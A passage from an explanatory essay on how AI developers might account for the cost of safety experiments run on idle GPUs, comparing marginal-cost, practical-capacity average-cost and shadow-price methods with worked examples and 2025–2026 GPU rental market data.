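Low off-peak prices make sense only while some capacity remains idle. In another version of the problem on the MIT exam, nighttime demand is 90 − *p* thousand GPUs and owning a GPU costs $8 a day. Daytime users pay $10 and use 90,000 GPUs. Nighttime users pay $2, which still includes nothing for capacity, and use 88,000, leaving only 2,000 idle.

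Now suppose that safety teams think of more experiments and nighttime demand rises to 95 − *p* thousand. At $2 they would want 93,000 GPUs, more than the company has. Economists call this a shifting peak, because giving the whole capacity charge to the day would make the night the busier period. One more GPU would now serve somebody in both periods, so the company should buy GPUs until the two users' payments above running cost add up to $8. If *q* is the number of GPUs in thousands, then

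(100 − *q* − 2) + (95 − *q* − 2) = 8,

which gives *q* = 91.5. The prices follow from each period's demand:

| | Firm peak | Shifting peak |
|---|---|---|
| Nighttime demand, thousands of GPUs | 90 − *p* | 95 − *p* |
| GPUs the company should own | 90,000 | 91,500 |
| GPUs in use at night | 88,000 | 91,500 |
| Daytime price | $10 | $8.50 |
| Nighttime price | $2 | $3.50 |
| Daytime users' share of the $8 | $8 | $6.50 |
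| Nighttime users' share of the $8 | $0 | $1.50 |

If nighttime demand grew to match daytime demand, daytime and nighttime users would each pay $4 of the $8. The textbook chapter *Peak-load Pricing* states the general result that either peak users pay the entire cost of capacity, or prices adjust until usage is the same in both periods.

The split between $6.50 and $1.50 depends on what each group is willing to pay, so an accountant who knew only the costs could not work it out. Steiner's 1957 paper has a section on whether prices based only on cost can achieve the best result.

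A defender of marginal cost could reply that the price should stay at ten cents because the example cluster still had 0.9 million unused GPU-hours after the safety experiments had run. If the cluster filled up on some nights, the company could charge more for those hours and keep the ten-cent price for the rest.

That reply is right in principle, but a monthly total doesn't show when the GPUs were idle. The 0.9 million hours may have fallen on weekends, while every usable GPU was busy on weekday nights. Spare capacity also attracts work. Alibaba's low-priority jobs used 90% of the standby hours available to them, and a safety team can nearly always use more by repeating an evaluation with more prompts. Once jobs are queuing for spare capacity, an extra one displaces another, and its cost includes the value of the displaced job.

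In a separate objection, Wenders (1976) argued in *Peak Load Pricing in the Electric Utility Industry* that electricity companies with several kinds of plant should almost always include some capacity cost in their off-peak prices. Some plants are expensive to build but cheap to run. They are worth building only if they run for much of the year, so off-peak demand is part of the reason to build them.

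An AI developer might similarly pay more for efficient chips because it expects to run them all night. But the saving in electricity cannot exceed the electricity bill, so if an hour's running cost is ten cents, each gap-filling hour could justify at most another ten cents of spending on efficiency. This objection therefore matters much less for GPUs than for power stations. The Caltech working paper *Peak Load Pricing* (1979) comes closer to the defenders' view. It extends the theory to a different pattern of running costs and concludes that off-peak users "should rarely shoulder the burden of capacity costs".

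### Slow evictions

Gap-filling jobs often don't give way at once, as Runway's delays of 20 to 30 minutes show. Suppose slow evictions in the example cluster waste 12,000 GPU-hours a month, or 2% of the gap-filling time. If the company values those hours at $2 each, the delays cost $24,000 a month and raise the marginal cost of a gap-filling GPU-hour from 10 cents to 14.

Defenders can accept this and add the delay to the price, since the gap-filling jobs cause it. NERSC charges jobs "according to the resources they made unavailable for other jobs". For a preemptible GPU job, it charges the full rate for the first two hours, when no other job can take the machine, and a quarter of that rate afterward. A ten-hour job is therefore charged as 2 + 8 × 0.25 = 4 full-rate hours.

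A developer could do the same with its own eviction records, and faster software would lower the charge. At Alibaba, where evictions took 13 seconds on average, the charge would be tiny. But GPU-hours don't capture the full cost of delay. A half-hour wait for an urgent test on the day of a product release could cost much more than the idle machines.

### Permanent programs and the next purchase

A single evaluation does not change how many GPUs a company buys, but a safety program that uses idle capacity every night for years might. For this reason, *Discussion Issues and Derivations*, a set of teaching notes from New York University's business school, rejects the assumption that excess capacity is free. A project that uses it can make the company run out of capacity sooner. The company then has to buy more earlier than planned or cut production of something else, and the project's cost is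 the present value of the cheaper option. The notes also reject charging the project a share of the equipment's book value, because that share does not measure what the company will have to spend or give up.

This cost can be much larger than the electricity. Suppose the company expects to buy a $100 million cluster in three years, and the safety program brings the purchase forward by one year. At an annual discount rate of 10%, the purchase costs $75.1 million in today's money if made in three years and $82.6 million if made in two, so the program costs the company $7.5 million. If the program uses 0.6 million GPU-hours a month during the two years before the purchase, that is about 52 cents per GPU-hour, five times the running cost.

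Joskow and Léautier draw a similar distinction between the short and the long run. Once a power plant exists, another megawatt-hour requires only fuel, but before the plant is built it also requires capacity. The short run is long in electricity because a large plant that runs around the clock takes about ten years from planning to completion, according to Resources' *Time of day electricity rates*. AI companies order new GPUs far more often, so a cost that is fixed for this month's experiments may not be fixed for next year's.

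The defenders' best reply is that gap-filling jobs should never make the company buy GPUs sooner. As reserved work grows, it takes up more of the existing GPUs and the safety experiments shrink. If the company buys more GPUs to prevent that, it should from then on charge the experiments for capacity like any other reserved job.

This works only if the people who order GPUs leave gap-filling jobs out of their forecasts. In the example cluster, reserved jobs used 75% of practical capacity, and the safety experiments raised the total to 85%. A manager who sees only the higher figure may order new machines too soon. Williamson studied the problem of capacity that can only be bought in large increments. Because GPUs are bought this way, the program may cost almost nothing extra for many months and then contribute to one very large bill.

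### Who should pay, and what a report is for

Even when off-peak use doesn't change what anyone buys, some people find it unfair that one group pays for the machines and another uses them almost free. *A contribution to peak load pricing* describes this objection and proposes that off-peak users pay a share of the capacity cost based on how much capacity they use. Defenders of marginal cost pricing can answer that daytime users would have needed the same machines anyway and lose nothing when others use them at night. Charging nighttime users more would also leave machines idle, as in the example with 2,000 extra idle GPUs.

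The efficiency argument assumes that users respond to the price. A safety team might run its experiments without paying anything, while the company's annual report counts them at $2 per GPU-hour. That reported figure would not leave any GPU idle unless managers used it to set the team's budget. The argument is therefore a strong reason to let researchers use spare GPUs cheaply, but a much weaker reason to report their work at ten cents an hour.

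## The case for average cost at practical capacity

Management accountants have a standard method for recording the cost of work done on spare GPUs, however little researchers pay for them. They charge every job the same hourly rate, regardless of why the company bought the machines, and show the cost of unused hours on a separate line. Under this method, a gap-filling GPU-hour in the example cluster costs $2.10, which is 21 times its marginal cost.

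### Used and unused capacity

The method starts from an identity that Cooper and Kaplan (1992) set out in *Activity-Based Systems*:

cost of capacity supplied = cost of capacity used + cost of unused capacity.

Cooper and Kaplan's example, which Meister (2003) summarizes, is an office where ten clerks process purchase orders. Each clerk costs $2,500 a month and can handle 125 orders, so the office costs $25,000 and can process 1,250 orders. In a month with only 1,000 orders, a traditional accountant would divide $25,000 by 1,000 and get $25 per order. Cooper and Kaplan instead divide a clerk's $2,500 by the 125 orders a clerk can handle, which gives $20 per order. The month's orders then cost $20,000, and the remaining $5,000 is the cost of unused capacity. The company still pays $25,000, but the cost assigned to each order no longer rises when there are fewer orders.

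Kaplan later simplified the method with Steven Anderson, the founder of a software and consulting firm. Their version, time-driven costing, charges each activity for the time it uses. Kaplan and Anderson (2004), in *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing*, work through a customer service department that costs $560,000 a quarter:

1. The department has 28 employees working eight hours a day, or 31,680 minutes each per quarter.
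2. Breaks, training and similar interruptions take up about a fifth of that time. This leaves roughly 25,000 minutes per employee and a practical capacity of 700,000 minutes for the department.
3. Dividing $560,000 by 700,000 minutes gives a rate of $0.80 per minute.
4. An order takes 8 minutes, an inquiry 44 and a credit check 50, so they cost $6.40, $35.20 and $40.
5. In one quarter the employees process 49,000 orders, 1,400 inquiries and 2,500 credit checks. This work takes 578,600 minutes and costs $462,880.
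6. The other 121,400 minutes are unused capacity and cost $97,120.

The next quarter is slightly busier, and employees work 593,600 minutes. This raises the cost of used capacity by $12,000 and lowers the cost of unused capacity by the same amount, to $85,120, while the department's total cost stays at $560,000.

### From the unused line to the safety line

The example cluster has a fixed cost of $12 million and a practical capacity of 6.0 million GPU-hours, which gives a rate of $2.00 per GPU-hour. The running cost adds $0.10 per GPU-hour, so the 0.6 million GPU-hours of gap-filling experiments cost $1.26 million.

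The table compares the month's costs with and without those experiments.

| | Without gap-filling jobs | With gap-filling jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved safety work | $0.315 million | $0.315 million |
| Gap-filling safety work | $0 | $1.260 million |
| All other work | $9.135 million | $9.135 million |
| Unused capacity | $3.000 million | $1.800 million |
| Total | $12.450 million | $12.510 million |

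The experiments make recorded safety spending five times as high, but they add only $60,000 to the company's bills. The other $1.2 million of the increase was already in the accounts as the cost of unused capacity.

This bookkeeping is correct, because the experiments did use those machines and fewer GPU-hours went to waste. But a reader who saw only the safety line might think the company had put another $1.26 million into safety. A developer that uses this method should publish the unused line next to the safety line, ideally for several months, so that readers can see when a rise in one matches a fall in the other.

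The cost of unused capacity is often large enough to matter in ordinary businesses too. *An Empirical Analysis of Capacity Costs*, a 2017 working paper from the US Census Bureau, covers 151,900 American manufacturing plants between 1974 and 2011. Taking the cost of unused capacity out of product costs raised the plants' operating profit margins by about 26%.

### Which hours to divide by

Accountants disagree about which measure of capacity should be the denominator of average cost. McNair and Vangermeersch (1996), in *Measuring the Cost of Capacity*, a statement for the Institute of Management Accountants, define two candidates besides theoretical and practical capacity. Budgeted capacity is the use that managers plan for the coming year, and normal capacity is the average use they expect over a longer period.

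Suppose that the cluster's jobs use 4.8 million GPU-hours in a normal month and that the developer budgeted for 5.0 million this month. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example. The possible denominators give the following results:

| Denominator | GPU-hours | Fixed cost per GPU-hour | Cost of gap-filling jobs, including running cost | Fixed cost not charged to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
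| Theoretical capacity | 7.2 million | $1.67 | $1.06 million | $3.50 million |
| Practical capacity | 6.0 million | $2.00 | $1.26 million | $1.80 million |
| Hours actually used | 5.1 million | $2.35 | $1.47 million | $0 |
| Budgeted capacity | 5.0 million | $2.40 | $1.50 million | −$0.24 million |
| Normal capacity | 4.8 million | $2.50 | $1.56 million | −$0.75 million |

The negative figures mean that the developer charged its jobs more than the cluster cost, because they used more hours than it had expected.

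McNair and Vangermeersch recommend theoretical capacity for reports to managers. They argue that with any lower figure, managers can't see some of the machines' potential and may build new plants they do not need. Theoretical capacity is hard to determine in many businesses, but for a cluster it is the number of GPUs times the number of hours in the period. The $3.5 million in the table would then include the cost of breakdowns and maintenance, which managers may well want to see.

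Theoretical capacity, though, sets too low a rate for pricing an experiment. At $1.67 per GPU-hour, the developer could not recover its fixed cost even if jobs filled every hour the machines can deliver. In the open textbook chapter *Cost Accounting and Production Capacity*, Masschelein prefers practical capacity in most cases because theoretical capacity overestimates what an organization can realistically produce.

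Normal capacity has the opposite fault, because in a normal month the accounts show no unused capacity, however many machines are idle. Masschelein's example is a finishing machine at Lehigh Steel, an American manufacturer, which costs $2.93 million to own, maintain and power. It ran for 4.06 million minutes but could have run for about 7.02 million. The cost is $0.72 a minute at normal capacity and $0.42 at practical capacity. Only the practical-capacity rate separates out the cost of the idle minutes, which is about $1.24 million.

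The choice also determines who pays for the idle machines. Lecture notes for an MIT course, *Managerial Accounting & Control* (2007), describe a factory whose fixed cost is also $12 million. It can make 100,000 units, so each carries $120 of that cost at practical capacity. Dividing by a budget of 75,000 units instead raises this to $160. If the factory sells 80,000 units and assigns $120 to each, $2.4 million of the fixed cost is left over, and the notes discuss whether customers should pay for it.

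### Rates that rise as work disappears

Dividing the cost by the hours used charges users for all the idle time. Kaplan and Anderson point out that this inflates the rate by 25% when utilization is 80%, and by 50% when it is 67%. In the example cluster, a GPU-hour would cost about $2.45 including electricity, 35 cents more than at practical capacity.

This gets worse if teams respond to the rate. Suppose teams pay for GPU time from their own budgets, and the safety team gives up its gap-filling experiments because $2.45 is too much. The $12 million is then spread over only 4.5 million GPU-hours, so the rate rises to $2.77. Another team, which uses 0.5 million GPU-hours, can now save money by renting machines elsewhere at $2.70. When it leaves, the rate for everyone else rises to $3.10. The cluster costs as much as before, except for some electricity, but a third of its practical capacity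 is idle and the remaining teams have a stronger reason to leave.

Accountants call this a death spiral. Martin, an accounting professor, notes that it can also happen when companies divide by planned production, since each cut in the plan raises the next rate. In a 1980 survey of 247 large American firms that Martin cites, planned production was still the most common choice, used by about 57%, while 21.1% used practical capacity. The survey is old, but it suggests that a developer's existing accounting system may well use a different denominator from the one Kaplan recommends.

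Hewlett-Packard's telecommunications division in Queensferry, Scotland, made this mistake, according to Meister's summary. When a customer postponed a major contract and production fell, the division raised its rates to avoid showing a large shortfall in its accounts, although the work had not become more expensive. Cooper and Kaplan object that a company should not treat unused capacity as a change in the cost of an activity.

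If the example cluster's rate had been based on practical capacity, it would have stayed at $2.10 as the teams left. Managers would have seen from the growing cost of unused capacity that they owned too many GPUs or had too little work for them.

### Equal charges for equal hours

The main advantage of this method for safety reporting is that it gives the same computing the same price. Suppose a researcher runs an evaluation for 1,000 GPU-hours on the team's reserved machines and repeats it on identical spare ones. At practical capacity, both runs cost $2,100. Under the version of marginal cost that puts the whole fixed cost on reserved jobs, the first run costs $2,770 and the second $100, so a company could greatly raise or lower its reported safety spending by moving experiments between queues.

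The price of a safety experiment also does not depend on what other teams do. With practical capacity as the denominator, a product's cost changes only when its own production requirements change, according to a discussion of a 1994 article by DeBruine and Sopariwala on Management And Accounting Web, a site that summarizes accounting research. If a developer's customers double their use of its models in March, its safety experiments should not appear cheaper than in February. The rate changes only when the cluster's cost or capacity does, so months are easier to compare.

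An auditor can check the result against the company's accounts, because the charges to jobs and the cost of unused capacity add up to the $12.51 million that the developer spent. According to McNair and Vangermeersch, many accountants wrongly believed that American accounting principles required companies to spread the cost of idle capacity over their products. McNair and Vangermeersch wrote that the practice was mostly habit, except in government contracts.

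Many companies set their internal rates in advance, but the accounts reconcile only if the developer uses actual costs or reports the difference. If the example developer sets a rate of $2.00 and the cluster's fixed cost turns out to be $12.6 million, the charges and the unused line will together fall $0.6 million short of that cost. *Time-Driven or Driver Rate-Based ABC*, an article in *Strategic Finance*, warns that faulty preset rates can produce large gaps of this kind and make people doubt the figures.

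### Money the company has already spent

Defenders of marginal cost will say that the method only relabels money the company has already spent. This is true on the day of the experiment, and proponents of the method agree that it does not predict short-run spending. Meister's summary of Cooper and Kaplan warns against using it to project short-run costs, and *Annotated Bibliography*, a guide to the literature on these cost systems, describes their article similarly.

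Their case concerns a longer period. *Activity-Based Cost Systems*, a chapter from a textbook Kaplan co-wrote, calls such costs "committed" rather than fixed, because managers can change them by buying more or less capacity next time. If the safety experiments ended permanently, the developer could let some leases expire and eventually save up to $2.00 for each GPU-hour it no longer supplied. According to the textbook, the saving appears only if managers cut the capacity or find other work for it.

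That condition is hard for gap-filling jobs to meet. A developer that owns its GPUs for daytime customers will keep them whether or not safety experiments run at night, so ending the experiments would save almost nothing. Even the permanent program in the earlier example, which brought forward the purchase of a cluster, cost only about 52 cents per GPU-hour. The full $2.00 is a reasonable long-run estimate for safety work that the company would buy machines to support, but is probably much too high for work that only ever uses spare capacity.

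Magee's *Capacity Cost and Capacity Allocation* offers a different defense. In its model, a manager pays for capacity and then decides which of a series of product proposals should use it. Ideally, the manager would charge each proposal the value of the best use it displaced. Under certain conditions, the original cost of the capacity approximates that value well, and the expected loss from charging it instead falls to zero as the number of proposals grows.

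A company that plans well stops buying GPUs when another one would bring in about as much as it costs, so the purchase price is some evidence of what GPU time is worth. But that price reflects the GPU's value over its whole life, and an idle hour tonight may be worth far less than an hour during tomorrow's peak. Magee's result is therefore better support for using $2.00 as a rough average value than for charging $2.00 for hours that nobody else wanted.

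### Charging the same for a worse service

The equal rate also does not reflect the difference between guaranteed and interruptible time. Guaranteed time is the better service, yet the method charges the same for an hour of either and can charge more per result for interruptible time.

Suppose an evaluation needs 100 GPU-hours on reserved machines but 130 on spare capacity, because it sometimes has to repeat work lost when it is interrupted. At $2.10 per GPU-hour, it costs $210 on reserved machines and $273 on spare capacity. If the developer wrote faster software for pausing jobs, its reported safety spending on the same evaluation would fall.

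Time-driven costing allows different rates for different groups of resources. For example, an accountant could give older GPUs a lower rate because they cost less to own. But reserved and gap-filling jobs often use the same GPUs, so the cluster's bills do not show how to divide the cost between the two kinds of job.

The developer could adopt a discount from elsewhere, such as NCAR's. If it charged gap-filling jobs 20% of the $2.00, plus the running cost, each GPU-hour would cost $0.50 and the experiments would cost $0.3 million. The other $0.96 million would return to the line for unused capacity, raising it to $2.76 million. The accounts would still add up, but the safety figure would depend on a discount unrelated to the developer's own costs.

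### Judging practical capacity

Practical capacity is an estimate. Kaplan and Anderson suggest about 80% of theoretical capacity for people and 85% for machines. They also suggest looking for the busiest past month without excessive delays or strain. They consider an error of 5% to 10% acceptable.

An error of that size would not matter much here. With a practical capacity of 6.0 million GPU-hours, the example cluster's gap-filling experiments cost $1.26 million. They would cost $1.39 million if the capacity were 5.4 million GPU-hours and $1.15 million if it were 6.6 million. Both figures are far closer to $1.26 million than to the $60,000 that marginal cost gives. A GPU operator can also replace the rule of thumb with its own records of failures and maintenance.

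Headroom is more open to dispute, since a manager might call it unavoidable and deduct it too. Deducting 1.2 million GPU-hours of headroom would reduce practical capacity to 4.8 million and raise the fixed rate to $2.50. But the cluster's jobs used 5.1 million GPU-hours, more than it could supposedly deliver. Usage can honestly exceed practical capacity by a little when the estimate is slightly off or people work unusually hard. Cooper and Kaplan's sample income statement, which McNair and Vangermeersch reproduce, includes unused capacity of minus $100 for engineering changes. Persistently negative unused capacity would suggest that the developer had deducted hours that jobs could use.

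Management And Accounting Web describes a case, from a 1997 article by Brausch and Taylor, of a company that changed how it measured capacity to make its operations look better. Departments running at 55% to 60% of their real capacity reported that they were nearly full, and the company built a second plant it did not need. Sales rose by 30%, but fixed costs tripled, profits turned into losses, and the share price fell by more than 75%. An AI developer that understated its practical capacity would make its safety spending look larger and could also mislead its own managers about when to buy more GPUs.

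### Who pays for the headroom

The example cluster still has $1.8 million of unused capacity after the experiments have run. Who should be responsible for that cost depends on why the company kept the GPUs free. *A Framework for Unused Capacity* (Balachandran, Li and Radhakrishnan, 2007) divides the reasons into uncertainty (about demand and processing times) and preparation for growth. Lewis-Goetz, an American hose and belt maker in Kaplan and Anderson's article, was preparing for growth. One of its plants was running at only 27% of capacity, and the vice president of operations was keeping the rest for a large contract that the company expected to win. Without that spare capacity, the company would have built new capacity to serve the contract.

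Other unused capacity is necessary even if demand never grows. Tanış and Özyapıcı (2012), in *The Measurement and Management of Unused Capacity*, criticize time-driven costing for not separating it from real surplus. In their example, a hotel has ten receptionists who can each work 11,424 minutes a month, but guests need only 33,600 minutes of their time. Three receptionists could do that work, so seven seem to be surplus, but staffing the desk around the clock takes 43,200 minutes a month, which requires four. Headroom for a chatbot is necessary in the same way.

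Kaplan's textbook recommends charging the cost of unused capacity to whoever made the decision that created it. If a company bought machines for a particular market and demand was disappointing, the unit responsible for that market should bear the cost as a lump sum rather than have it spread over the products it made. If a division manager keeps capacity for future growth, the division should bear the cost.

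The cost of planned headroom also needs to be separated from the cost of a forecasting mistake. Martin's *Example of Activity-Based Costing Variance Analysis* adapts a case from Kaplan and Cooper's book *Cost and Effect* (1998). A department that can handle 5,000 orders has a budget of $280,000, or $56 per order. It plans for 4,000 orders but receives 3,800. The 1,000 orders of capacity it planned to leave unused cost $56,000, and the unexpected shortfall of 200 orders adds $11,200. In a cluster, the first amount would be charged to the managers who asked for headroom and the second to those who overestimated demand.

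A computing case in the same textbook uses different hourly rates instead of a lump sum. Towerton, a brokerage firm, runs 76 servers for the eight busiest hours of the day and 19 for the other sixteen. A server costs $6 an hour and can process 50 units of work in that time, so a unit costs $0.12 off-peak. At the peak it costs $0.30. The higher figure is what results if peak users pay for 19 servers for eight hours and for the 57 extra servers for the whole day:

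(19 × 8 × $6 + 57 × 24 × $6) / (76 × 8 × 50) = $0.30.

Peak users therefore pay for the extra machines while they sit idle at night. This resembles peak-load pricing, except that off-peak users still pay the full $6 for each server-hour they use. An AI developer that copied Towerton would keep charging gap-filling jobs $2.10 and add the cost of idle GPUs to the price of reserved jobs at busy times.

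A lump-sum charge for headroom can lead to double counting when safety experiments use that headroom. Suppose reserved jobs leave 1.5 million GPU-hours free, and 1.0 million of these are headroom for the company's chatbot. The accountant follows the textbook and charges the chatbot team $2.0 million. The safety team runs all 0.6 million GPU-hours of its experiments in that headroom. Charging the safety team $1.2 million for the machines as well would count those 0.6 million hours twice.

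The accountant can avoid this by cutting the chatbot team's charge to $0.8 million. The chatbot would then look cheaper to run, although it needs as much headroom as before. Alibaba's rebate for departments that put their GPUs on standby is a milder version of this approach.

Alternatively, the chatbot team could keep the whole $2.0 million charge because it asked for the headroom and can take the GPUs back whenever it needs them. *Capacity Rights and Full Cost Transfer Pricing*, a theoretical paper on companies with several divisions, studies a related kind of internal pricing, in which a division's payments over time cover the cost of acquiring capacity and the running costs of what the division receives. If the chatbot team pays for its headroom on those terms, the safety team pays only the running cost. A developer could therefore charge every GPU-hour to some team at full cost and still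 record either $1.26 million or $60,000 for the same safety experiments, depending on which team it held responsible for the headroom.

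## The case for the shadow price of scarce compute

The shadow price is based on the value of the work the developer had to turn away, while marginal cost and average cost are based on its bills. An evaluation on a GPU nobody else wanted costs the developer only electricity, but one that keeps a paying customer waiting can cost more than the machine does.

### A separate price for every hour

Suppose that a developer has *G* working GPUs and a list of jobs that could use them. In hour *t*, job *j* wants up to *d*<sub>jt</sub> GPUs, and each one would produce *v*<sub>jt</sub> dollars of value. Running a GPU for an hour costs *c*. The developer decides how many GPUs to give each job, *x*<sub>jt</sub>, so as to make

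Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> (*v*<sub>jt</sub> − *c*) *x*<sub>jt</sub>

as large as possible. No job can get more GPUs than it wants, and the jobs together cannot use more than the company has:

Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>jt</sub> ≤ *G* in every hour *t*.

Each of these hourly limits has a multiplier, *s*<sub>t</sub>, which is the amount by which total value would rise if the company had one more GPU in that hour. This is the shadow price. In the best allocation, a job gets every GPU it wants if *v*<sub>jt</sub> − *c* is above *s*<sub>t</sub>, and none if it is below. The multiplier also satisfies

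*s*<sub>t</sub> × (*G* − Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>jt</sub>) = 0.

The term in brackets is the number of idle GPUs. If any are idle, the shadow price must be zero. A safety experiment therefore costs *c* + *s*<sub>t</sub> per GPU-hour, which is its own running cost plus the value of the GPU to someone else.

Take a company with 100 GPUs and a running cost of 10 cents. In one afternoon hour, its jobs want 120 GPUs:

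| Afternoon job | GPUs wanted | Value per GPU-hour | GPUs received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 60 | $8 | 60 |
| Capability experiments | 30 | $5 | 30 |
| Data processing | 30 | $3 | 10 |

One more GPU would allow more data processing worth $3 and use 10 cents of electricity, so the shadow price is $2.90. A safety experiment that takes a GPU in that hour costs $2.90 plus 10 cents for its own electricity, or $3.00 in total, which is the value of the best job turned away.

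At three in the morning, the jobs need only 70 GPUs. One more GPU would add nothing, so the shadow price is zero and the experiment costs 10 cents. Advocates of the shadow price and defenders of marginal cost agree on how to value the experiment at night. In the afternoon, the $3.00 figure is higher than the example cluster's average cost of $2.10.

The $3.00 price applies only to small experiments. An evaluation that used 64 GPUs for an hour in the afternoon would displace all 10 GPUs of data processing, all 30 of capability experiments and 24 that serve customers. The loss would be $30 + $150 + $192 = $372, almost twice the $192 obtained by valuing all 64 GPU-hours at $3.00.

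The afternoon figure also assumes that a job turned away is lost for good. Suppose instead that data processing can wait until night, when the 30 idle GPUs have room for it, and loses only 20 cents of value per GPU-hour by waiting. Each GPU-hour of safety experiments in the afternoon then delays one GPU-hour of data processing, so it costs 20 cents plus its own electricity, or 30 cents instead of $3.00. GPU time can therefore be cheap even when the queue is long, if the jobs in it lose little by waiting.

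### Charging for delay

Computer scientists took up this problem when many people had to share one machine. Norman Nielsen's *The Allocation of Computer Resources* (1970) examined whether prices could be used to allocate computer time. Haim Mendelson's *Pricing Computer Services* (1985) added the cost of queueing. Users who submit a job consider their own wait but not the extra wait they cause for others, so an efficient price includes the cost of that extra wait.

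The queueing formula that explained Runway's headroom gives the size of this charge. If λ jobs arrive per hour at a machine that can finish μ, the average job takes 1/(μ − λ) hours from arrival to completion. One more job per hour lengthens that time by about 1/(μ − λ)², and λ jobs per hour suffer the delay. If an hour's delay costs *w* dollars per job, the charge should be

*w*λ / (μ − λ)².

With a machine that can finish 100 jobs an hour and a delay cost of $5 per hour, the charge rises steeply as the machine fills up:

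| Jobs arriving per hour | Average time to completion | Charge per job |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | $0.10 |
| 80 | 3 minutes | $1.00 |
| 90 | 6 minutes | $4.50 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | $19.00 |

Even at half load the charge is above zero, because jobs arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. The jump from zero to $2.90 in the two-hour example is therefore a simplification.

The charge for gap-filling jobs would be lower than this. If they release their GPUs immediately when reserved jobs need them, they delay only other gap-filling jobs, which in the example cluster are all safety experiments. A researcher deciding which experiment to run first should still consider those delays. But the company has given up nothing outside safety, so anyone calculating what its safety work cost should leave these delay charges out of the total.

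### Idle GPUs beside a long queue

A company can badly need more compute while some of its GPUs are idle. Stranded GPUs are one reason, and the formula can account for them if each type of GPU at each site has its own limit and shadow price.

Suppose 1,000 GPUs on one fast network are all in use, and a queued training run would produce $6 of value for every extra GPU-hour there. Another 50 older GPUs are free at a different site, too far away to join the run. The company should be willing to pay nearly $6 an hour for more GPUs on the fast network and nothing for more of the old ones. An evaluation on the old GPUs therefore costs only electricity, even though the training team is short of GPUs.

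How long a GPU is free matters in the same way. A job that needs half an hour to load its model and data cannot use a GPU that is free for 20 minutes, so a gap that short may have value only to a team with very short jobs.

The largest known mismatch involved a whole data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, which SpaceX gained when it acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using the site for its Grok models. Connecting it to two other campuses more than 10 miles away caused delays, its network was aging, and it contained several generations of Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Anthropic is using the same machines for inference (answering users' requests). One request needs far fewer GPUs than a training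 run, so the mixture of chips does less harm. The GPUs were therefore worth much more to Anthropic, which had customers waiting, than to SpaceX for training Grok.

### The rental market in 2025 and 2026

Rental prices give some outside evidence of what GPU time is worth. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 market participants. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%. On-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, had sold out for every type of GPU. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the suppliers it asked had none.

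On-demand prices gave little warning of the shortage. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows H100s quoted at $2.20 to $3.00 at the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, then marked "Sold Out" from February to April. Suppliers set these prices and rarely change them, so a shortage first appears as a lack of machines. If a developer had valued its GPU-hours in March at the last quoted price, it could not have bought any at that price.

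Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth but saw revenue and usage grow at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026. The company had been lowering some subscribers' limits on its coding tool at peak hours, and stopped when it obtained more capacity, according to its announcement *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Limits that tighten only at busy times are good evidence that the shadow price differed between day and night, but they don't show how high it was.

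Rents were still volatile in the fall. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the H100 price on Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7. The latest prices, for November 28, are in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which puts the H100 at $2.95 per GPU-hour, the H200 at $6.88, and the newer B200 and B300 at $9.52 and $10.85. These figures can't extend SemiAnalysis's series on one-year contracts because they measure something different.

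Meanwhile, parts of the shortage were easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, summarizes a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12.

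Musk replied that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He has an interest in making the market look healthy, but one would expect this split if connected and scattered GPUs have separate shadow prices. Gap-filling experiments mostly use scattered GPUs, so their cost could fall in the same month that a company's training teams run shorter of machines.

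### Renting out a data center

A company that uses GPUs it could rent out gives up the rent. The Colossus 1 agreement shows how much capacity one such deal can involve. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), published on May 6, announced that Anthropic would get access to the site's more than 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic's own statement adds that it would use all of the site's capacity. Both companies said the machines would serve Claude subscribers, and neither announcement gave a price.

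The price appeared two weeks later in SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing. Willison (2026) quotes the passage: Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The filing also covers some capacity at Colossus 2, a newer site. Fortune (2026) puts the total at roughly 325,000 GPUs and reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000. With 730 hours in a month, Anthropic's rent works out as

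$1.25 billion / (325,000 × 730) = $5.27 per GPU-hour,

and Google's as about $11.46. The difference presumably reflects newer chips.

If SpaceX had kept 1,000 of the GPUs it rented to Anthropic and run its own safety experiments on them, it would have given up about $3.8 million a month in rent. What it originally paid for the chips doesn't change that figure, and why it did not need them matters little. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who read the deal as a sign that Grok would fall behind, since "you don't give up training or inference capacity" while trying to stay at the frontier. On both his reading and Bloomberg's, the rent was worth more to SpaceX than its own use of the machines.

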